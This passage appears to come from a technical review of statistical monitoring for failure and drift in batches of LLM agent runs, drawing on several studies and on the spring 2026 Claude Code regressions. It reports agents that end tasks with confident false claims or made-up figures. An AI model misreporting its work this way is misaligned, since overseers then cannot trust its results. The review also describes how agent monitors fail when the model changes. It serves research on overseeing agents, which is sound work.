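Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones, which makes a plain token count a strong competitor. Researchers usually compare such scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On finished runs, CURA's combined score reached 0.828 and the token count 0.802, a difference that could easily be chance. While runs were still going, CURA with a 10% allowance caught 41% of failures in a stricter test on separate data. A CUSUM on tokens alone and a simple step limit each caught 34%, so a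 team that already counts steps has most of the benefit. With a 5% allowance, the token CUSUM was slightly ahead of CURA.

Kumar and colleagues also tried using the alarm to rescue runs. They reran 70 of the failed tasks and let a stronger model step in whenever the alarm fired. It fired on 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 tasks then succeeded. Giving all 70 to a stronger planner from the start also rescued 23, so using the alarm achieved the same result with about half the interventions. But some tasks succeed on a second attempt by luck, and they estimate that this could account for 13 successes in each group. They didn't test interventions at random moments, which would have shown how much the timing of the alarm contributed.

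Over all 361 tasks, the scheme gained 23 successes and lost 8 because of false alarms, raising the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 84.5%. Stopping flagged runs outright, with the limit set to flag 10% of successes, saved 28% of the tokens but cut the share solved to 72.3%.

The alarm works best when the agent struggles for a long time without making progress. It caught 61% of failures on tasks involving several applications but none on document or media-player tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly with a confident false claim.

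A batch controller that had only such flags would detect a rise in failures more slowly than one with test results. If the failure rate rises from 20% to 40%, the share of flagged runs rises only from 13.7% to 20.9%, so each run gives less than a fifth of the information that a pass or fail would. A CUSUM on the flags would need roughly 200 runs to detect the change, compared with 53 for a CUSUM on test results.

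### A monitor under a new model

That calculation assumes the flags keep the same meaning after drift. Dubey (2026) tested this assumption in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a study of 2,823 runs by three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey's monitor learns from healthy runs to predict each next step, and a CUSUM adds up the prediction errors. Dubey planted most of the faults so as to know when each failure began.

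| Planted fault | Share detected, depending on the data set |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors that set off further errors | 17% to 100% |
| Agent abandons its goal abruptly | 66% to 86% in four of five sets |
| Garbled tool results | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detects faults that change what the agent does, but often misses bad data that the agent handles normally. Adding signals about the content of tool results raised detection of faults in that content from 27% to 58%, but the monitor still missed wrong numbers in the right format.

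Accumulating evidence also helped more when more steps remained after the fault. Dubey's monitor detected 9 percentage points more failures than a simpler monitor with no memory when at most three steps remained, and 40 points more when nine or more remained.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In 30 runs without planted faults, the agents failed 11 times. Seven of those runs ended without an answer, and a five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven. In three others the agent made up a figure, and the monitor caught one of these. Even after recalibration, the monitor flagged 36% of the healthy runs. The sample is too small to establish a detection rate, but it gives little support for relying on the monitor.

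The most important result for batches is that a monitor calibrated on one model can fail on another. Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen 2.5 and used it unchanged on Llama 3.1, with the same tasks, tools and planted faults. The monitor's AUROC was 0.527, hardly better than guessing, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC was 0.885, so the signals were still informative and only the baseline for normal behavior was wrong. CURA had a milder version of this problem. Its false-alarm rate tripled when Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planner.

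This is a failure for someone monitoring single runs, but it could be useful on a batch chart. If a service switched models at run 200 and the share of flagged runs jumped to 75%, a CUSUM of flags would signal within a few runs. But a switch to a better model could produce the same jump, so the chart would reveal the switch without showing whether the work had suffered.

### Simple checks and repairs

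Dubey's best results came from ordinary programs that need no baseline or alarm limit. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required.

| | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Check of totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Both checks | 96% | 0 of 63 |

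Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these same runs, which gave the checks an unfair advantage. On 120 new runs, the two unchanged checks together still caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. They also worked without adjustment on Llama, where the monitor had failed.

These tasks end in a sum that a program can recalculate. Most work can't be checked this way, though a test suite can check code in much the same way. A third check, which tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can produce, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. That record still doesn't justify halting a batch on a single flag, because the false-alarm rate could be about one in 600, and at that rate a healthy batch of 400 runs would stop nearly half the time. Repeated flags of this kind are better tracked on a chart, like failed tests.

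Dubey then tried to repair 55 failed runs by rolling each back to the last point where the agent had gathered facts and letting it continue from there. A plain retry recovered 16% of them, and telling the agent which check had failed recovered 45%. Adding details of the error, sometimes including the correct total, recovered 36%, so the benefit apparently didn't come from supplying the answer. After allowing for the five kinds of prompt compared, only the 45% result was clearly better than a plain retry. Across all 120 runs in that test, telling the agent which check had failed raised the success rate from 52% to 73% without making any correct run fail.

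Retrying did not help when the tool itself was broken, because the agent got the same bad result again. A batch controller that retries every failure will have this problem whenever failures share a cause.

### Monitors that keep learning

Nobody is available to recalibrate a monitor during an unattended run. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, built one that recalibrates itself. It predicts whether a robot arm will fail at its current task. After every run, it uses the outcome to refit its last layer and adjust its alarm limit.

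The limit changes only after successful runs, since a false alarm can't happen in a failed one. With a 10% target, a false alarm raises the limit by 0.045, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm. In the tests, adjusting the limit after failures too reduced false alarms to 0.5%, but it also reduced the share of failures caught from 94% to 29%.

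In simulation, the researchers changed the lighting, the objects, the camera and the wear on the robot without giving the monitor any information about the changes. The false alarm rate averaged 8.2% to 8.9% across the test sets, but it was 19% to 37% when lighting and objects changed together. Under those conditions, 45% to 78% of runs failed, which left fewer successful runs for correcting the limit.

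Jadhav and colleagues also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms in which the task and the version of the robot's model changed without warning. After the change, a fixed monitor had an AUROC of 0.536, and one that kept learning had 0.656. Both scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a change, but by runs 21 to 30 the learning monitor scored 0.71 and the fixed one 0.51. Before the change, the learning monitor did worse, scoring 0.56 to the fixed monitor's 0.62.

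An alternative is to wait for a drift detector to fire before retraining. In the simulations, this did worse than never updating. On the set used to design the system, the detector fired a median of 17 runs late.

A batch chart has a different purpose, for which self-adjustment can be harmful. A monitor that always keeps its false-alarm rate near 10% removes one sign that something has changed, just as the moving baseline of Helm and colleagues absorbed slow drift. The worst change would have shown up quickly in the outcomes. The failure rate in one test set rose from 17% to 77%, and the CUSUM from the standing example detects a rise to that level in about 14 runs. A team can let its run monitors adjust themselves as long as it charts the outcomes against a fixed baseline.

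### Unattended programs in a changed environment

The nearest published test of drift across runs concerns programs that agents write. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write and improve programs for five kinds of task, then ran each program without the agent in an altered environment. The tasks included playing arcade games, adding and removing servers as demand changed, and compiling reports from several apps. The researchers asked the agents to build in checks on whatever the program relied on. They ran each program ten times under each alteration and counted it as failing if it kept less than half its usual score.

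The study compared the built-in checks with two outside monitors. One, an outcome rule, raised an alarm when the number of successes in a run fell below half the program's normal average. The other, a general monitor, learned the usual range of many recorded quantities from 20 normal runs and raised an alarm when any quantity left its range. The table shows the share of failures each missed, for programs written by OpenAI's Codex.

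| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Server scaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld (reports from apps) | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The general monitor's low miss rates are less impressive because it also raised many needless alarms. In the first three tasks, it raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. In Craftax, it raised them on 68% of days when nothing had changed. The outcome rule raised needless alarms in at most 11% of the cases where programs coped with the change. When the outcome is visible, a one-line rule about success works better than a sophisticated search for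 anything unusual.

Failures are harder to detect in AppWorld because a program can't verify that its report is correct. But after Cao and colleagues told Codex that it would be called back only if a check failed, the share of failures its new programs missed fell from 95% to zero in AppWorld and from 69% to 6% in Seaquest. Three open models given the same information still missed 84% to 100%.

Codex could usually repair the failures that its checks had missed. Without being told what had changed, it fixed 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in server scaling and all 55 in AppWorld. In replayed deployments, repairs made after a timely alarm recovered most of the lost value, whereas even a perfect repairer that waited for the program's own checks recovered almost none.

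This supports putting the alarm outside the agents' control and basing it on outcomes. It is weaker evidence of how fast a batch rule would work, because each alteration was in force for all ten scored runs, so the comparison of monitors doesn't measure detection delay. The definition of failure also covered only severe drops in performance. A batch whose success rate fell from 80% to 60% wouldn't have counted, because it would have kept three quarters of its performance.

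### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The best-documented case of real drift in a coding agent was much less severe and took weeks to resolve. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 to three separate changes.

| In effect | Change | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sessions that used the default |
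| 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| 16 to 20 April | New instructions limited the length of the agent's messages | Sessions with the new instructions |

Each change reached a different group of users at a different time, so their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble separating the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the engineers, who needed more than a week to find its cause.

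Anthropic had tested the limits on message length internally for several weeks without seeing a loss. During the investigation, it removed lines from the instructions one by one and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and the company withdrew the limits.

If a drop of that size means that failures rise from 20% to 23%, a comparison of two versions needs about 2,900 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A CUSUM designed for that rise would need around 800 runs to detect it, so this is another drift too small to catch within one batch.

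A team that ran a batch every night would have had at most one batch in progress when the default effort changed. Every batch for the next month would have started after the change, so a rule that only compares early and late runs within a batch would have found no difference in them. To detect the change in those batches, the team would have needed a saved baseline from February.

Records of what the agents did may have been more sensitive to the drop in quality than their results. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude Code had shifted from researching before it edited towards editing first. The audit came after the complaints, and Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all of its findings. But the number of files an agent reads before its first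 edit is easy to record, and a team could use its own old batches to test whether that number is a useful signal. InfoQ also quotes a user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive work but goes unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later.

Anthropic promised to run broader evaluations for every change to the instructions. For changes that might reduce quality, it also promised gradual releases and soak periods, during which a change runs for a while before wider release.

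### Watching the service from outside

Customers can also test a service themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method in which a script asks the model for a single token and records the model's probabilities for the possible choices. Changing the model's weights, or the way a provider runs it, tends to shift those probabilities. Checking every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

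The researchers monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers replied to questions about the changes. Both declined to give details, but one said it made changes regularly. At that rate, any one of these services would change during an eight-hour nightly batch about once in 1,900 nights. Claude Code had three harmful changes in seven weeks. All three were in the product around the model and did not affect the API, the direct connection to the model, so probing the API would not have detected them.

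MarginLab, an independent company, gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, and reports the pass rate. The company says it always uses the latest release, as quoted by qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, so the results reflect software updates as well as changes to the model. These are in effect sentinel tasks for everyone who uses the product. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the change in pass rate needed for significance at the 5% level.

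| Period | Tasks | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 points |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points |

A real drop of the size shown in the last column would reach significance only about half the time. The 3% drop in April would have been too small to reach significance in the daily or weekly figures. It also lasted only four days, so averaging over four weeks would have shrunk it to less than half a point.

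Daily significance tests also give false alarms, about one every 20 days if nothing changes. A CUSUM would make better use of the same 50 tasks. Suppose the normal pass rate is 55% and it falls to 45%. By the approximations used earlier, a CUSUM that gives one false alarm a year would detect the fall in about five days. The daily test would detect it in three or four days, but with many more false alarms.

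### The missing trial

None of these studies involved halting a batch. No published trial seems to have used a stopping rule to control a queue of agent tasks and measured how often it stopped the queue unnecessarily and how much bad work it prevented.

Some systems come close to halting a batch. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses a pass/fail CUSUM across runs to retire a shortcut that an agent has stored in memory once the shortcut stops working, but the rest of the work continues. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) proposes a rule for work that agents start early, on a guess about what they will need. The rule cuts back this work when the estimated success rate over 100 trials falls more than 20% below that of the previous 500. In a long queue with the standing example's failure rates, it would react about 80 runs after the change. However, the rule is only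 a design, and a batch of 400 would end before it had enough history.

Practitioners' accounts favour stopping after a streak of failures. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, recommends pausing a model or provider that keeps failing, to avoid paying for runs that will probably fail too. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports a case in which an agent halted its own series of chemistry calculations. After three failures in a row, the agent decided that this was a pattern and committed to stopping if it happened again. After the fourth, it stopped the series, found a fault in the computing setup and patched it. One correct stop can't show how often an agent would halt healthy work.

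*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) has a better trial design, though it tested a model that answers questions rather than an agent. From the 200th time step, the researchers sent the model prompts that it couldn't answer correctly. They measured the average time to an alarm and checked separately that false alarms stayed below a 15% limit.

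A trial on agents could use batches of 400 coding tasks in random order. Half of the batches would run unchanged. In each of the others, the experimenters would introduce one fault at a random run, such as a switch to a weaker model, a faulty release of the agent software, a broken test environment or a wrong note in the shared rulebook. Every batch would continue to the end, and the controller would only record when each rule would have halted it. The experimenters could then compare a CUSUM, a limit on consecutive failures and a cap on total failures on the same runs, and use the runs after each alarm to measure what halting would have saved. They would need held-out tests to count bad work that had passed the visible tests.

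Measuring false stops would account for most of the cost. If a rule stops 5% of healthy batches, testing it on 200 of them would estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. Those batches would take 80,000 runs. At a dollar per run, the top of the range in *AgentAssay*, they would cost $80,000, about half the cost of the Bun migration.

Experimenters could run a cheaper version by recording a few thousand healthy and faulty runs once and splicing them into artificial batches. This would give good estimates of the detection delay for each kind of fault. But splicing breaks the links between runs that share a service or a repository, and those links are a major cause of false stops, so the experimenters would still need some complete batches.

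Recorded batches can't test the response to an alarm either. That would require a controller to pause real queues, run its sentinel tasks and decide whether to resume, while a second set of queues with the same faults ran without the controller.
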